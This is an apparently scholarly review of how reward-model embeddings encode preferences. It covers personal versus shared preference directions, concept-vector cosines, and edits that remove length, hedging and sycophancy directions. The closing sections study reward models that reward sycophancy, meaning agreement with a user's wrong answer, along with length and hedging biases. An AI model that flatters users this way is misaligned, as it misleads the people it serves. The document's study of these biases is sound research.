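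The only known response from LoRe's developers is private correspondence that, according to Eldagla and colleagues, indicates that the preprocessing fault affected the published accuracies. Exactly what happened is still unclear, since 71.0% is far below the 98% that the faulty code produced.

The bracket direction would have passed several of the five tests. It predicted held-out choices, would have easily beaten random directions, and would have reappeared in any new sample prepared with the same code. Editing the text would have exposed it, because putting brackets around a preferred answer should have sharply lowered that answer's score.

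### Separating shared and personal preferences

Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, splits each person's weights into two parts:

kᵢ = k̄ + δᵢ

The first part, k̄, is the same for everyone, and Vk̄ is called the population direction. The second part, δᵢ, is personal. The comparisons alone cannot determine this split, because one could add a constant to k̄ and subtract it from every δᵢ without changing a prediction. RBD settles it with penalties on length. It minimises

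average of log(1 + e^(−V(k̄ + δᵢ)·z)) + λ_pop |Vk̄|² + λ_δ × (average of |Vδᵢ|²)

With a large λ_δ, it is cheaper to put anything that people share into the population direction.

RBD also allows negative weights, so two people who want opposite things can share one direction. LoRe needs two, v and −v, much as a DRM keeps both signs of every component. On simulated people with conflicting tastes, RBD with one direction reached an accuracy of 0.890 and LoRe with two reached 0.888, while LoRe with one was at chance.

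Eldagla and colleagues used embeddings from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model with d = 4,096, and two collections of human judgements. In the first, PRISM, 1,500 people in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect" (described in *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). RBD used data from 1,029 of these people, who had a median of only 15 held-out pairs each. The second, Community Alignment, has about 233,000 comparisons from people in five countries. The team used 200 of these people who wrote in English and had made at least 50 usable choices, with a median of 225.

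On Community Alignment, the original reward head ranked 64.0% of held-out pairs correctly, RBD about 67.0% and LoRe about 60.8%. LoRe had fitted 99.5% of its training pairs, so it had mostly memorised them.

The personal terms contributed nothing to RBD's advantage. Keeping them changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019 compared with setting every δᵢ to zero. The change was −0.0012 ± 0.0024 with the penalty removed, so the penalty shrinking these terms does not explain the lack of a gain. There was also no gain among the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each. On both datasets, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than the direction of another person picked at random.

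The team then tried the situation for which such methods are meant, in which a new person arrives with a few choices. They fitted V and k̄ on 140 people, froze both, and learned only δᵢ for each of the remaining 60:

| Choices from the new person | Population direction | After adapting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.666 | 0.654 | −0.012 ± 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.666 | 0.655 | −0.011 ± 0.010 |
| 25 | 0.666 | 0.663 | −0.003 ± 0.004 |
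| 50 | 0.666 | 0.661 | −0.005 ± 0.003 |

Adapting never helped, but the population direction outperformed the original head by 0.029 on these 60 people. None of them had contributed to it, so it captured something about the dataset that also applies to new people.

### Planting preferences to check the method

A null result like this could mean that there was nothing to find or that the method could not find it, so Eldagla and colleagues ran RBD on data for which they knew the answer.

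They first built 60 simulated people, each of whom liked a few of ten attributes and disliked a few others. A Claude model wrote 1,200 answers, with high and low examples of every attribute for each prompt, and all the simulated people judged the same pool. Sharing the pool mattered because if each person had judged answers written for them, a single direction for "written for the judge" would have predicted everyone's preferences. The preferences would then have seemed to differ from person to person even though one shared direction explained them.

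On one split of these data, the original head scored 0.480, a single direction fitted to everyone scored 0.522, and a person's own fitted direction scored 0.911. Averaged over four random seeds, a person's own direction beat another person's by 0.40, compared with roughly zero on the real datasets. Even here, RBD could predict well without finding the right vector. In a related test, about half of the fitted directions were closer to another person's true direction than to that of the person they were fitted to.

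The second control used the real PRISM embeddings. The team chose a direction, removed each difference vector's existing component along it, and added a signal of a chosen size, so that one group of people preferred movement along the direction and the other preferred the opposite. Accuracy was 0.54 without a signal and 0.83 with a signal half as long as a typical difference vector. RBD can therefore find a personal preference of this size with about 15 pairs per person.

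But a planted signal half the length of a difference vector is very large. In 4,096 dimensions, the projection onto a random direction is typically 1/64 of a vector's length, so the planted signal was about 32 times the size of the natural variation along such a direction. It accounted for roughly a fifth of the total variance, which would probably make it one of the first principal components. The only other strength Eldagla and colleagues tried was eight times larger, and they acknowledge that real preferences could be weaker than any they planted.

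Both controls also use preferences constructed to be linear in the embedding. They show that RBD can find a personal direction if one exists, but they don't test whether a reward model trained to give everyone the same score keeps information about the features on which people's preferences differ in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

### What the null result excludes

RBD's personal terms seem unlikely to produce an average gain of even one percentage point for these 200 Community Alignment participants with this reward model. A strong effect in a few people might still not be visible in the average. If four of the 200 each gained ten percentage points, the average would rise by 0.2 points, about the size of the noise.

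Accuracy also misses differences that leave the ranking unchanged. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a separate baseline and slope for each PRISM participant, because some people give higher ratings than others or use more of the scale. This reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.58% but left pairwise accuracy at 0.6834, since multiplying rewards by a positive number and adding a constant cannot change which of two answers scores higher. The participants therefore differ measurably, though much of the difference Raj found is in how they use a rating scale rather than which answers they like.

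Another possibility is that the data contain little disagreement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, who had left office years earlier, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa, so personal taste hardly affects which answer is better. The participants also chose their own prompts, which lets a model trained on everyone's choices pick up some personal differences without knowing who is asking. Kirk and colleagues point out that such a model can learn which answers suit which kinds of prompt. If people who ask about religion like a certain tone, the model can learn to reward that tone in answers about religion.

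People are also inconsistent, which makes a small personal signal harder to find. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants to both rate and rank the same four conversations, the top-rated conversation was also the top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time.

Their main experiment suggests that there is a small personal signal. They invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 of them talked to several versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. One version had been trained on everyone's PRISM ratings. Another also had settings learned from the participant's own ratings, which weighted a shared set of components, as in LoRe. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled version 4.33 points above the untuned model and the personal version 5.78 points above it. The 1.46-point difference between the two was statistically significant, but the difference in final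 rankings was not. They didn't test the personal version with another participant's settings, so some of the 1.46 points could come from how that version was trained, and individual tailoring accounts for at most about a quarter of the total improvement.

The null result is therefore evidence against large, stable, linear differences between people in these data, and leaves smaller ones open.

### Different vectors with similar scores

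Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether the population direction was stable. They split 941 Community Alignment participants into two groups and fitted a direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.372, an angle of 68 degrees. Yet the two directions' scores on held-out pairs correlated at 0.924, and the first group's direction predicted the second group's choices almost as well as the second group's own direction did (0.670 versus 0.672).

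The comparison with the original reward head is more extreme:

| Directions compared | Cosine | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Population directions from two separate groups | 0.372 | 0.924 |
| Population direction and original head, Community Alignment | 0.055 | 0.749 |
| Population direction and original head, PRISM | 0.012 | 0.630 |

As noted earlier, this can happen when embeddings vary much more along some directions than others. For directions a and b, and the covariance matrix Σ of the difference vectors, the correlation between their scores is

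aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Changing a vector along a direction in which the data vary little has hardly any effect on the scores. In the two-group case, suppose that each group's direction is the sum of a part common to both groups and a part of its own, with all three parts perpendicular. A cosine of 0.372 between the two directions then means that the separate part makes up 63% of each direction's squared length. If the variance of the data is about 20 times as large along the common part as along the separate parts, the separate part contributes less than 8% of the variance in each group's scores, and the two groups' scores correlate at 0.924.

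Eldagla and colleagues also removed the original head's component from the population direction, which lets us calculate a similar ratio for that head. On Community Alignment, the removal shortened the direction by only 0.15% but reduced its correlation with the head's scores from 0.749 to 0.078. For such a small component to have this effect, scores along the head must vary about 19 times as widely as scores along the remainder. The same calculation for PRISM gives about 10 times.

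Removing this component barely changed accuracy on PRISM, from 0.633 to 0.629. On Community Alignment, accuracy fell from 0.705 to 0.663, which erased more than half of the population direction's lead over the original head in that experiment. The authors write that removing the component does not change the accuracy, which is nearly true only on PRISM.

The fit ends up almost perpendicular to the original head because, as in the small-margin formula, a direction with a very large variance needs only a small weight. The plain average of preferred minus rejected embeddings, which does not adjust for variance, has a cosine with the original head of 0.43 on PRISM and 0.45 on Community Alignment. The same comparisons can therefore give a direction with a substantial component along the head or one almost perpendicular to it, depending on how the analyst fits it.

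These ratios are also consistent with the earlier hypothesis that reward training stretches the embedding along the reward head. They are not a clean test of it, because the remainder comes from a fit that favours low-variance directions, so it may vary less than a typical direction.

Vectors can also be unstable because the fit was stopped too early. When Eldagla and colleagues stopped after 1,500 steps, ten random starting points gave directions with an average cosine of 0.82. After 10,000 steps the average was 0.9999. Accuracy rose only from 0.680 to 0.681 between those points, so it gave little sign that the directions were still changing. A strong signal is easier to recover. When the team planted a single preference for fluency in everyone's data, the fitted direction had a cosine of at least 0.98 with the planted one.

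An angle is therefore a poor basis for naming a reward direction. Two directions can make different angles with a vector for "confidence" and still rank nearly all answers the same way. Comparing scores avoids this problem, but only for the kind of answers compared. Differences between two heads could start to matter if developers trained a language model against one of them, since training might push answers along directions that hardly varied before. Even for ordinary answers, a moderate correlation between scores does not make two directions interchangeable. Scores from the PRISM and Community Alignment population directions are moderately correlated, but on Community Alignment pairs the PRISM direction was right 59.8% of the time and the Community Alignment direction 70.5%.

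### Five examples of a criterion and five choices by a person

DRM improved substantially on the RPR benchmark with five labelled pairs per attribute, whereas RBD got slightly worse with five choices per person. This is probably mainly because the labels mean different things. Each RPR label follows from a written criterion, so all five humour examples favour the answer that better fits a request for humour. One person's five choices concern five different prompts and may mostly reflect a preference for correct, clear answers, which the population direction already covers.

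The best single component for humour in Gemma-2B-RM ranks 96% of the humour pairs correctly. If an analyst chose that component's sign by majority vote over five such pairs, the sign would be right more than 99.9% of the time. If a personal taste determined so few choices that its direction agreed with only 55% of them, five choices would give the right sign only 59% of the time. The analyst would need about 270 choices to be right 95% of the time, which is more than the 225 made by the typical participant in the Community Alignment experiment.

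The two studies also use different baselines. Luo and colleagues compared DRM with a head trained only on general preferences. The closest equivalent in Eldagla and colleagues' study is the step from the original reward head to the population direction, which improved accuracy on new people by 0.029. In both cases the gain came from learning the preferences in a particular set of labels. Eldagla and colleagues also tested for a further improvement specific to one person. Luo and colleagues didn't test DRM for this, because they used benchmark categories in place of individual users.

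## Comparing reward directions with named concept vectors

One way to label a reward direction is to measure its accuracy on benchmarks. Another is to build a vector for a property, such as confidence, from examples and measure its cosine similarity with the reward direction. This needs no preference data and works for any property that examples can illustrate. But the interpretation depends on how large a cosine is expected by chance and on who wrote the examples.

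### From text pairs to a cosine

The method starts from pairs of texts that differ in one property. In the *reward-lens* library, Nadaf runs both texts through the reward model, subtracts the embedding of the text without the property from the embedding of the text with it, and averages over the pairs. Call this average difference g. The concept vector is g/|g|, and its cosine with a reward direction w is

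cos(w, g) = w·g / (|w||g|)

If w is the reward head, w·g is the average score of the texts with the property minus the average score of the texts without it. The cosine is this difference divided by the product of the lengths of w and g, so it is positive when the texts with the property score higher on average.

Any other difference between the two groups of texts also goes into g. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses closely matched pairs, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a looser pair for formality, where one prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other asks for a text to a friend about the quarter. These prompts also differ in audience and medium, and their replies probably differ in length.

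An average difference estimates the direction in which an embedding moves when a property is added, which can differ from the direction that best detects the property. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) compared the two directions in image networks, using controlled images for which the true change was known. The weights of a trained classifier were better at separating images with and without the concept, but a vector fitted to the concept's pattern was closer to the true direction. A reward direction is used to score embeddings, so it could detect a property well and still have a low cosine similarity with the concept vector.

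### How large a cosine chance produces

A random direction in d dimensions has a typical cosine of 1/√d with any fixed direction, because its squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1. For d = 4,096, this is the 1/64 mentioned earlier, or about 0.016. About 5% of random directions have a cosine beyond ±1.96/64, or about ±0.031.

A cosine of 0.035 is therefore significant at the 5% level. Its square is 0.0012, so the concept accounts for about 0.1% of the reward direction's squared length. The test shows only that a direction drawn uniformly at random would rarely have a cosine this large, which is a weak result for a trained direction. But a small cosine doesn't guarantee a small effect on scores. The nearly perpendicular directions discussed earlier produced strongly correlated scores.

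Uniformly random directions are also too lenient a baseline when embeddings vary mostly along a few axes. Concept vectors are averages of embedding differences, so they tend to lie along those axes. If two vectors were random within the same eight-dimensional subspace, their typical cosine would be 1/√8, or about 0.35, however many dimensions the full space had.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) illustrates the size of this effect. The pairwise cosines of its 500 concept vectors, in a space of 5,376 dimensions, averaged 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.281, about 20 times what uniformly random directions would give. Random directions in a space of 12 or 13 dimensions would have a similar spread. Some of the concepts were related, but the list covered more than 20 categories, so most pairs were unrelated.

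Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared three kinds of random direction. They built a vector for resisting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, in the language model Qwen3-14B. They then measured its cosine with 320 random directions of each kind:

| Random directions | Standard deviation of cosine | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
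| Uniform over the whole space | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the first eight principal components | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Average of the same text pairs, each flipped at random | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The second row implies that about nine-tenths of the concept vector's squared length lies in eight of roughly 5,000 dimensions. In the third row, randomly flipping the pairs removes any consistent difference in sycophancy, but the resulting vector often still points close to the original or its opposite. This happens because the differences within pairs lie largely along one line, so random flips mostly change where on that line their average falls. Using more pairs does not fix this, because the average's components along the line and off it shrink at the same rate.

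Comparing a concept's cosine with those of random directions that have the same covariance as the embeddings can be too strict a test. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that the 95% limit for a cosine under this test was 0.26 in OLMo-3, 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.995 in Qwen2.5-7B. A single coordinate held 32% of the variance in Llama and 59% in Qwen, so nearly all the random directions pointed along it and hardly any concept could have passed the test.

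Reblitz-Richardson's main fix is to rescale every coordinate to equal variance before computing both the directions and the limit. After rescaling, the variance in Llama was spread as if over about 89 equal dimensions, which would put the 5% limit near 0.21, almost seven times the uniform limit. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) had earlier applied the same general idea, subtracting the average cosine between randomly chosen words before interpreting other cosines.

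A more direct check would use the same method and the same writer to build vectors for properties that should not matter to the reward, such as mentioning rivers. If the cosines between these vectors and the reward direction were as large as those for confidence or safety, the named concepts would have no special relationship to that direction.

### Eleven concepts and two reward directions

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the reward model Skywork. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 550 pairs of texts for eleven concepts. The team compared the concept vectors with Skywork's original head and with the population direction, which they fitted here to the choices of 941 people. They used 10,000 random directions to set the 5% limit.

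| Concept | Population direction | Same, with the head's component removed | Original head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.252 |
| Helpfulness | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.494 |
| Fluency | 0.062 | 0.063 | −0.042 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.408 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.362 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.030 | −0.394 |
| Factuality | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.457 |
| Sycophancy | −0.032 | −0.020 | −0.401 |
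| Safety | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.424 |
| Values | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.444 |
| Creativity | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.383 |

For the population direction, the first seven concepts pass the test. Sycophancy is almost exactly at the limit, and the team does not count it. Correcting for testing eleven concepts would raise the limit to about 0.044, and five would still pass. Confidence has the largest cosine but accounts for only 0.6% of the direction's squared length. The original head has much larger cosines, with absolute values between 0.25 and 0.49 for every concept except fluency.

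The lenient null is probably a bigger problem for the head. Scores vary far more along the head than along most directions, so it may have sizeable cosines with many vectors, including irrelevant ones. The population direction, however, comes from a fit that gives less weight to high-variance directions. When the team randomly flipped the preference labels and refitted the population direction, no concept passed the test. They report only one refit per dataset, but the result suggests that the small cosines come from people's choices.

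Removing the head's component from the population direction reduces the average size of the cosines from 0.046 to 0.036, or by about a fifth. This suggests that most of the direction's alignment does not come from its small overlap with the head, contrary to what Eldagla and colleagues write.

Nadaf tested the same Skywork head with six other concept vectors and found cosines from 0.245 to 0.340. Confidence (0.261) and hedging (0.245) both had positive cosines, though they ought to be opposites. If the head rewarded confidence itself, hedging should have had a negative cosine. The simplest explanation is that the texts written to show either property were also better or fuller answers than the texts they were paired with. Helpfulness had a cosine of 0.290 in this test and 0.494 in the other, for the same reward model, so the cosine depends heavily on the choice of texts and perhaps on how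 each team extracted the embeddings.

Cosines can also conflict with direct tests of the reward model. Both teams found a positive cosine for confidence, but when Nadaf compared hedged and authoritative versions of answers with the same content, Skywork gave the authoritative versions lower scores. That test had only two pairs, so it is little more than a reason to run a larger one.

A second reward model, ArmoRM, mixes 19 separate scores in proportions that depend on the prompt, so the single direction tested was an average. None of its cosines exceeded 0.080, and Nadaf concluded that ArmoRM's reward does not align cleanly with any single concept. Yet 0.080 is larger than any of the population direction's cosines, seven of which Eldagla and colleagues count as significant. Both descriptions are accurate, because a cosine of 0.080 is five standard deviations from zero for uniformly random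 directions but accounts for 0.6% of the squared length.

### Two writers, two concept vectors

Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether a concept vector depends on the model that writes the examples. They gave two writing models exactly the same prompts for six concepts and compared the resulting vectors. To measure sampling noise, they split each writer's pairs in half and computed a vector from each half:

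| Concept | Cosine between halves, first writer | Cosine between halves, second writer | Cosine between the two writers' vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.953 |
| Formatting | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.930 |
| Diversity | 0.956 | 0.986 | 0.831 |
| Fluency | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.775 |
| Confidence | 0.972 | 0.952 | 0.758 |
| Repetition | 0.850 | 0.945 | −0.248 |

The mean cosine between writers is 0.667, but repetition lowers it a lot, and the other five concepts average 0.85. Noise cannot explain the disagreement between writers. Given the agreement between halves, the cosines would be about 0.95 to 0.99 if both writers' texts were samples of the same underlying direction. All six are lower, though creativity and formatting are only slightly so.

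The two repetition vectors point in partly opposite directions, although the team inspected both sets of texts and found them correct. A side effect that differs between writers could cause this. Suppose one writer's repetitive answers are longer than their counterparts and the other's are shorter. If the first coordinate is repetition and the second is length, the two vectors might be (1, 1.3) and (1, −1.3). Both contain the same amount of repetition, but their cosine is −0.26. Splitting either writer's texts in half would not reveal the problem, because both halves have the same side effect.

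In this example, averaging the two vectors leaves only repetition. Eldagla and colleagues recommend averaging over several writers, or at least using the same writer throughout and reporting which one. Averaging cannot remove side effects that all the writers share, and language models trained on similar data may share many.

The concepts' cosines of 0.03 to 0.08 with the reward direction are not really comparable to the cosine of 0.667 between the writers' vectors, which measures how well a concept vector reproduces. The team argues that the smaller cosines are hard to trust because they fall below 0.667, but a more useful check is to repeat the comparison with the second writer's vectors. The team did this for the population direction. The concepts stayed in the same order, but diversity fell below the limit, so the result for an individual concept can depend on the writer.

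The source of the examples may matter in other settings too. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) extracted vectors for the same cue from several question sets. In Gemma-3 12B, two of these vectors and one from the pooled data had pairwise cosines of 0.72 to 0.91, but a vector from another set aligned with none of them. That vector came from a much earlier layer, so the dataset may not be the reason.

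Using a single writer is still common. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one model wrote all 64 pairs for each concept. As a safeguard, the researchers dropped the vector for xylophones because adding it did not make the model talk about xylophones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests another check, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the final vector. This average can be low even when vectors computed from two halves of the pairs agree closely. With 25 pairs in each half, the two vectors can have a cosine of 0.85 even if a typical pair's difference has a cosine of only about 0.43 with the true average.

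### How far named attributes overlap

Many of the eleven concept vectors are close to being copies of one another. Safety and values have a cosine of 0.98, so any reward direction will have nearly the same cosine with both. Eldagla and colleagues summarise the overlap with the effective rank, which estimates how many distinct directions a set contains. Put the vectors side by side in a table and compute its singular values, which measure how far the set extends along each of its main perpendicular directions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the singular values divided by their sum, then

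effective rank = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …)

The effective rank of the eleven unit-length concept vectors would be 11 if they were all perpendicular and 1 if they were identical. It was 3.48, and five concepts related to quality had an effective rank of only 1.54. These values show a lot of overlap, since even two vectors 60 degrees apart have an effective rank of 1.93. For their simulated people, the team replaced most of the quality concepts with stylistic ones, but the resulting twelve concepts had an effective rank of only 5.19.

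Nadaf found similar overlap among directions for four qualities, with cosines from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM.

A perpendicular basis cannot give each of these attributes its own axis. If one axis points exactly along the safety vector, no axis perpendicular to it can have a cosine above 0.20 with the values vector. If the two axes share the error equally, each is 39 degrees from its concept vector. Even for the least similar pair of qualities in Skywork, each axis would be 16 degrees from its concept vector. The directions that read the attributes are not perpendicular either, because two concept vectors with a cosine of 0.98 have exact probes, within their plane, with a cosine of −0.98.

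As in the example of politeness and caution, we would expect the first component to capture what the attributes share, here general quality, and later components to capture contrasts such as "safe but unhelpful". This fits the DRM results for Llama3-8B-RM, where head_0 scored highest on several attributes.

Some of the overlap may come from the examples rather than the reward model. If a writer makes every "high" text a better answer, all the concept vectors will share a quality component, as the results for confidence and hedging suggest. Testing tightly matched pairs would show how much overlap remains. Until then, 3.48 is better read as the number of distinct directions in this set of texts than as the number of attributes Skywork can distinguish.

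### Principal components as concept detectors

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares how well directions found by different methods detect a concept. The benchmark covers 500 concepts and two layers each of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the methods learn from 144 texts, half of which contain it, and then score about 72 new ones. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

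| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average embeddings | 0.942 |
| Linear probe (a trained classifier) | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and to steer) | 0.938 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen using the labelled texts | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without the model's embeddings | 0.914 |
| First principal component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing description | 0.695 |
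| First principal component of the texts with the concept | 0.652 |

Both principal-component methods do far worse than a simple difference between averages. The first is more similar to DRM because it also analyses differences between embeddings, but its pairs are random and do not share a prompt. Neither method uses labels to choose the direction. The sign of each component is also arbitrary, and any component with its sign reversed would lower the average.

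The comparison tests only the first principal component, while DRM uses labelled pairs to weight 100 heads, so it is weaker evidence against DRM than it appears. Sparse autoencoder features improved from 0.695 to 0.917 when labels were used to choose the feature, and principal components might improve in the same way. AxBench is good evidence against naming the first component after the concept the data were collected for, but it doesn't rule out that a later component would detect that concept.

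The high scores may also partly reflect differences between the models that wrote the texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts with the concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote the texts without it, so a difference between averages partly separates the two models' writing. The success of word counts shows that surface cues help a lot with detection. Wu and colleagues made the test harder by adding GPT-4o-mini texts that use a related word in a different sense, which limits how much a detector can gain from recognising which model wrote a text.

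Later work has narrowed the gap between methods that learn from labels and methods that only use labels to choose among features learned without them. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds a dictionary of regions without labels, then uses labels to pick a region for each concept. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, this method scored 0.937, compared with 0.946 for both the difference in means and the probe, and 0.965 for ReFT-r1. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that choosing sparse autoencoder features with labelled data also made them much better at steering a model's output, though prompting still worked better.

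A single direction may represent some concepts poorly. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) studied concepts with many possible values, such as animals and countries. For steering, subspaces centred on the average embedding of the examples worked more reliably than single directions. Much of the advantage came from the centre rather than the choice of basis, so there is little reason to prefer one set of axes over another for such concepts.

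## Interventions that add or remove a direction

A network can carry information it never uses, so a high cosine or detection score does not show that a reward model uses a property. Trained classifiers often find such unused features, according to *Line of Sight* (2025). In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a language model chose between two actions in a game. Its activations strongly encoded the incentive to pick one action over the other, but its choices only weakly reflected that incentive. An intervention gives stronger evidence because it tests whether changing the representation changes the output.

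Three projects have together intervened on 13 reward models, removing directions for properties such as length and hedging or adding directions for named concepts. All three used labelled examples to find their directions. Nobody seems to have added or removed unsupervised principal components in the same way.

### Removing a direction from an embedding or a head

Write h for the embedding of one answer and p for a unit vector. The number p·h measures how far h extends along p, so subtracting that much of p leaves nothing along p. The general form of the intervention replaces h with

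h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1 it removes the direction, with α = 0.5 it halves it, and with α above 1 it reverses the sign of what was there. The new score is

w·(h − α(p·h)p) = (w − α(w·p)p)·h

so editing every embedding has the same effect as editing the reward head once. For a pair of answers, the score difference changes by −α(w·p)(p·z). When α = 1, this deletes the direction's own term from the weighted sum.

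If p points along the average difference between texts with and without a property, removing it is guaranteed to make the average scores of the two groups equal, whatever the property is. The experiment becomes informative when researchers check whether the gap in scores also closes on new texts and whether the model's other judgements change.

Those judgements can get worse even when the attributes are independent in the data. In the earlier 60-degree example, suppose the head gives 1 point per unit of politeness and 1 point per unit of caution. Removing the politeness direction a₁ by perpendicular projection lowers the reward for politeness to 0, but it also halves the reward for caution, because the caution direction has a component along a₁. *LEACE* (2023) derives the edit that removes all linear information about a property while changing the embeddings as little as possible, which is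 usually not a perpendicular projection. Here it replaces h with h − (b₁·h)a₁, where b₁ is the exact probe for politeness, and the reward for caution stays at 1.

### Length, hedging and position

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) applied the perpendicular projection to four recent reward models built on Llama or Qwen and an older one built on DeBERTa.

For length, they took school maths problems and collected a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer, which was nearly three times as long. The direction p runs from the concise correct answers to the verbose ones. If length had no effect, a reward model would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often in both versions. The table gives how often it did so, in per cent:

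| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa favoured long answers, while the four newer models penalised them, probably because their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length. Removing the direction closed most of the gap in four models and about a quarter of it in Skywork-Llama-8B.

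The result was stronger for hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and after the removal the average drop was close to zero. The models still tended to prefer the direct version of an answer when they had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when they had not. The edited scores no longer depend on p, so this preference must come from other directions, in which hedging affects right and wrong answers differently.

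The evidence on position bias, a preference for options listed in a particular position, comes mostly from one model. Averaged over four sets of multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 22.3 to 6.4 points. In the other models, the average changed by less than 1.5 points.

The edits barely changed general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark described earlier, the five models averaged 70.1% before any edit. Removing length or position lowered the average to 69.3%, removing hedging left it at 70.1%, and a combined edit lowered it to 69.3%. Among the four newer models, the largest drop from a single removal was 1.9 points.

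Accuracy can stay stable even if the removed direction carried more than bias. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2, yet accuracy changed by less than a point in all three Skywork models. The hedging direction probably overlapped with general quality, and the remaining directions could still rank the answers almost as well. Fein and colleagues instead interpret such narrowing as a loss of spurious rewards, but hedging is unlikely to have accounted for three-quarters of the gap on a benchmark of safety, reasoning and chat.

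A test with stated confidence supports this explanation. Each answer was given a label of low, medium or high confidence, and the test measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model had picked the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in Skywork-Llama-8B and from 0.271 to 0.102 in AllenAI-Llama-8B. Removing half of the component (α = 0.5) left the correlation unchanged in Skywork-Llama-8B and raised it in AllenAI-Llama-8B. In the two Llama models, the same directions held both a bias and useful information.

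The length direction also depended on the texts used to define it. When Fein and colleagues applied the direction from maths answers to RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and answer length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores on RewardBench 2 already increased with length, so the team's description of the rise as the reversal of an overcorrection fits only the maths problems, where the model penalised length.

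For open-ended prompts, they built new directions from the longest and shortest of 64 sampled answers. They then had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to new prompts. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On a length-adjusted measure, the chosen answers improved for four of the five models and got worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B. In a similar test on maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, with nearly all of the gain coming from DeBERTa.

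Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a linear fix depends on both the reward model and the texts used to build the direction, and that some models may encode a bias along several directions. They also note that most of their tests use questions with checkable answers, although reward models matter most where answers are hard to check.

### Agreement with the user

The same method failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message and found the direction that separates agreeing replies from disagreeing ones. Agreement is harmful when the reward model would have been right by itself and switches to the user's wrong answer, and useful when it would have been wrong and switches to the user's right answer. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each kind of switch occurred, averaged over four question sets:

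| Reward model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Useful, before | Useful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67 | 64 | 44 | 29 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46 | 35 | 47 | 26 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26 | 18 | 44 | 26 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52 | 50 | 82 | 28 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29 | 24 | 39 | 27 |

In every model, removing the direction reduced useful agreement more than harmful agreement. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, it eliminated most of the useful agreement and barely changed the harmful kind.

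Fein and colleagues classify sycophancy as a complex bias that resists linear correction. Agreement may still have a direction, but a good reward model should reward agreement when the user is right and penalise it when the user is wrong. Deleting the direction cannot make the weight on agreement depend on whether the user is right, because it sets that weight to zero for every answer.

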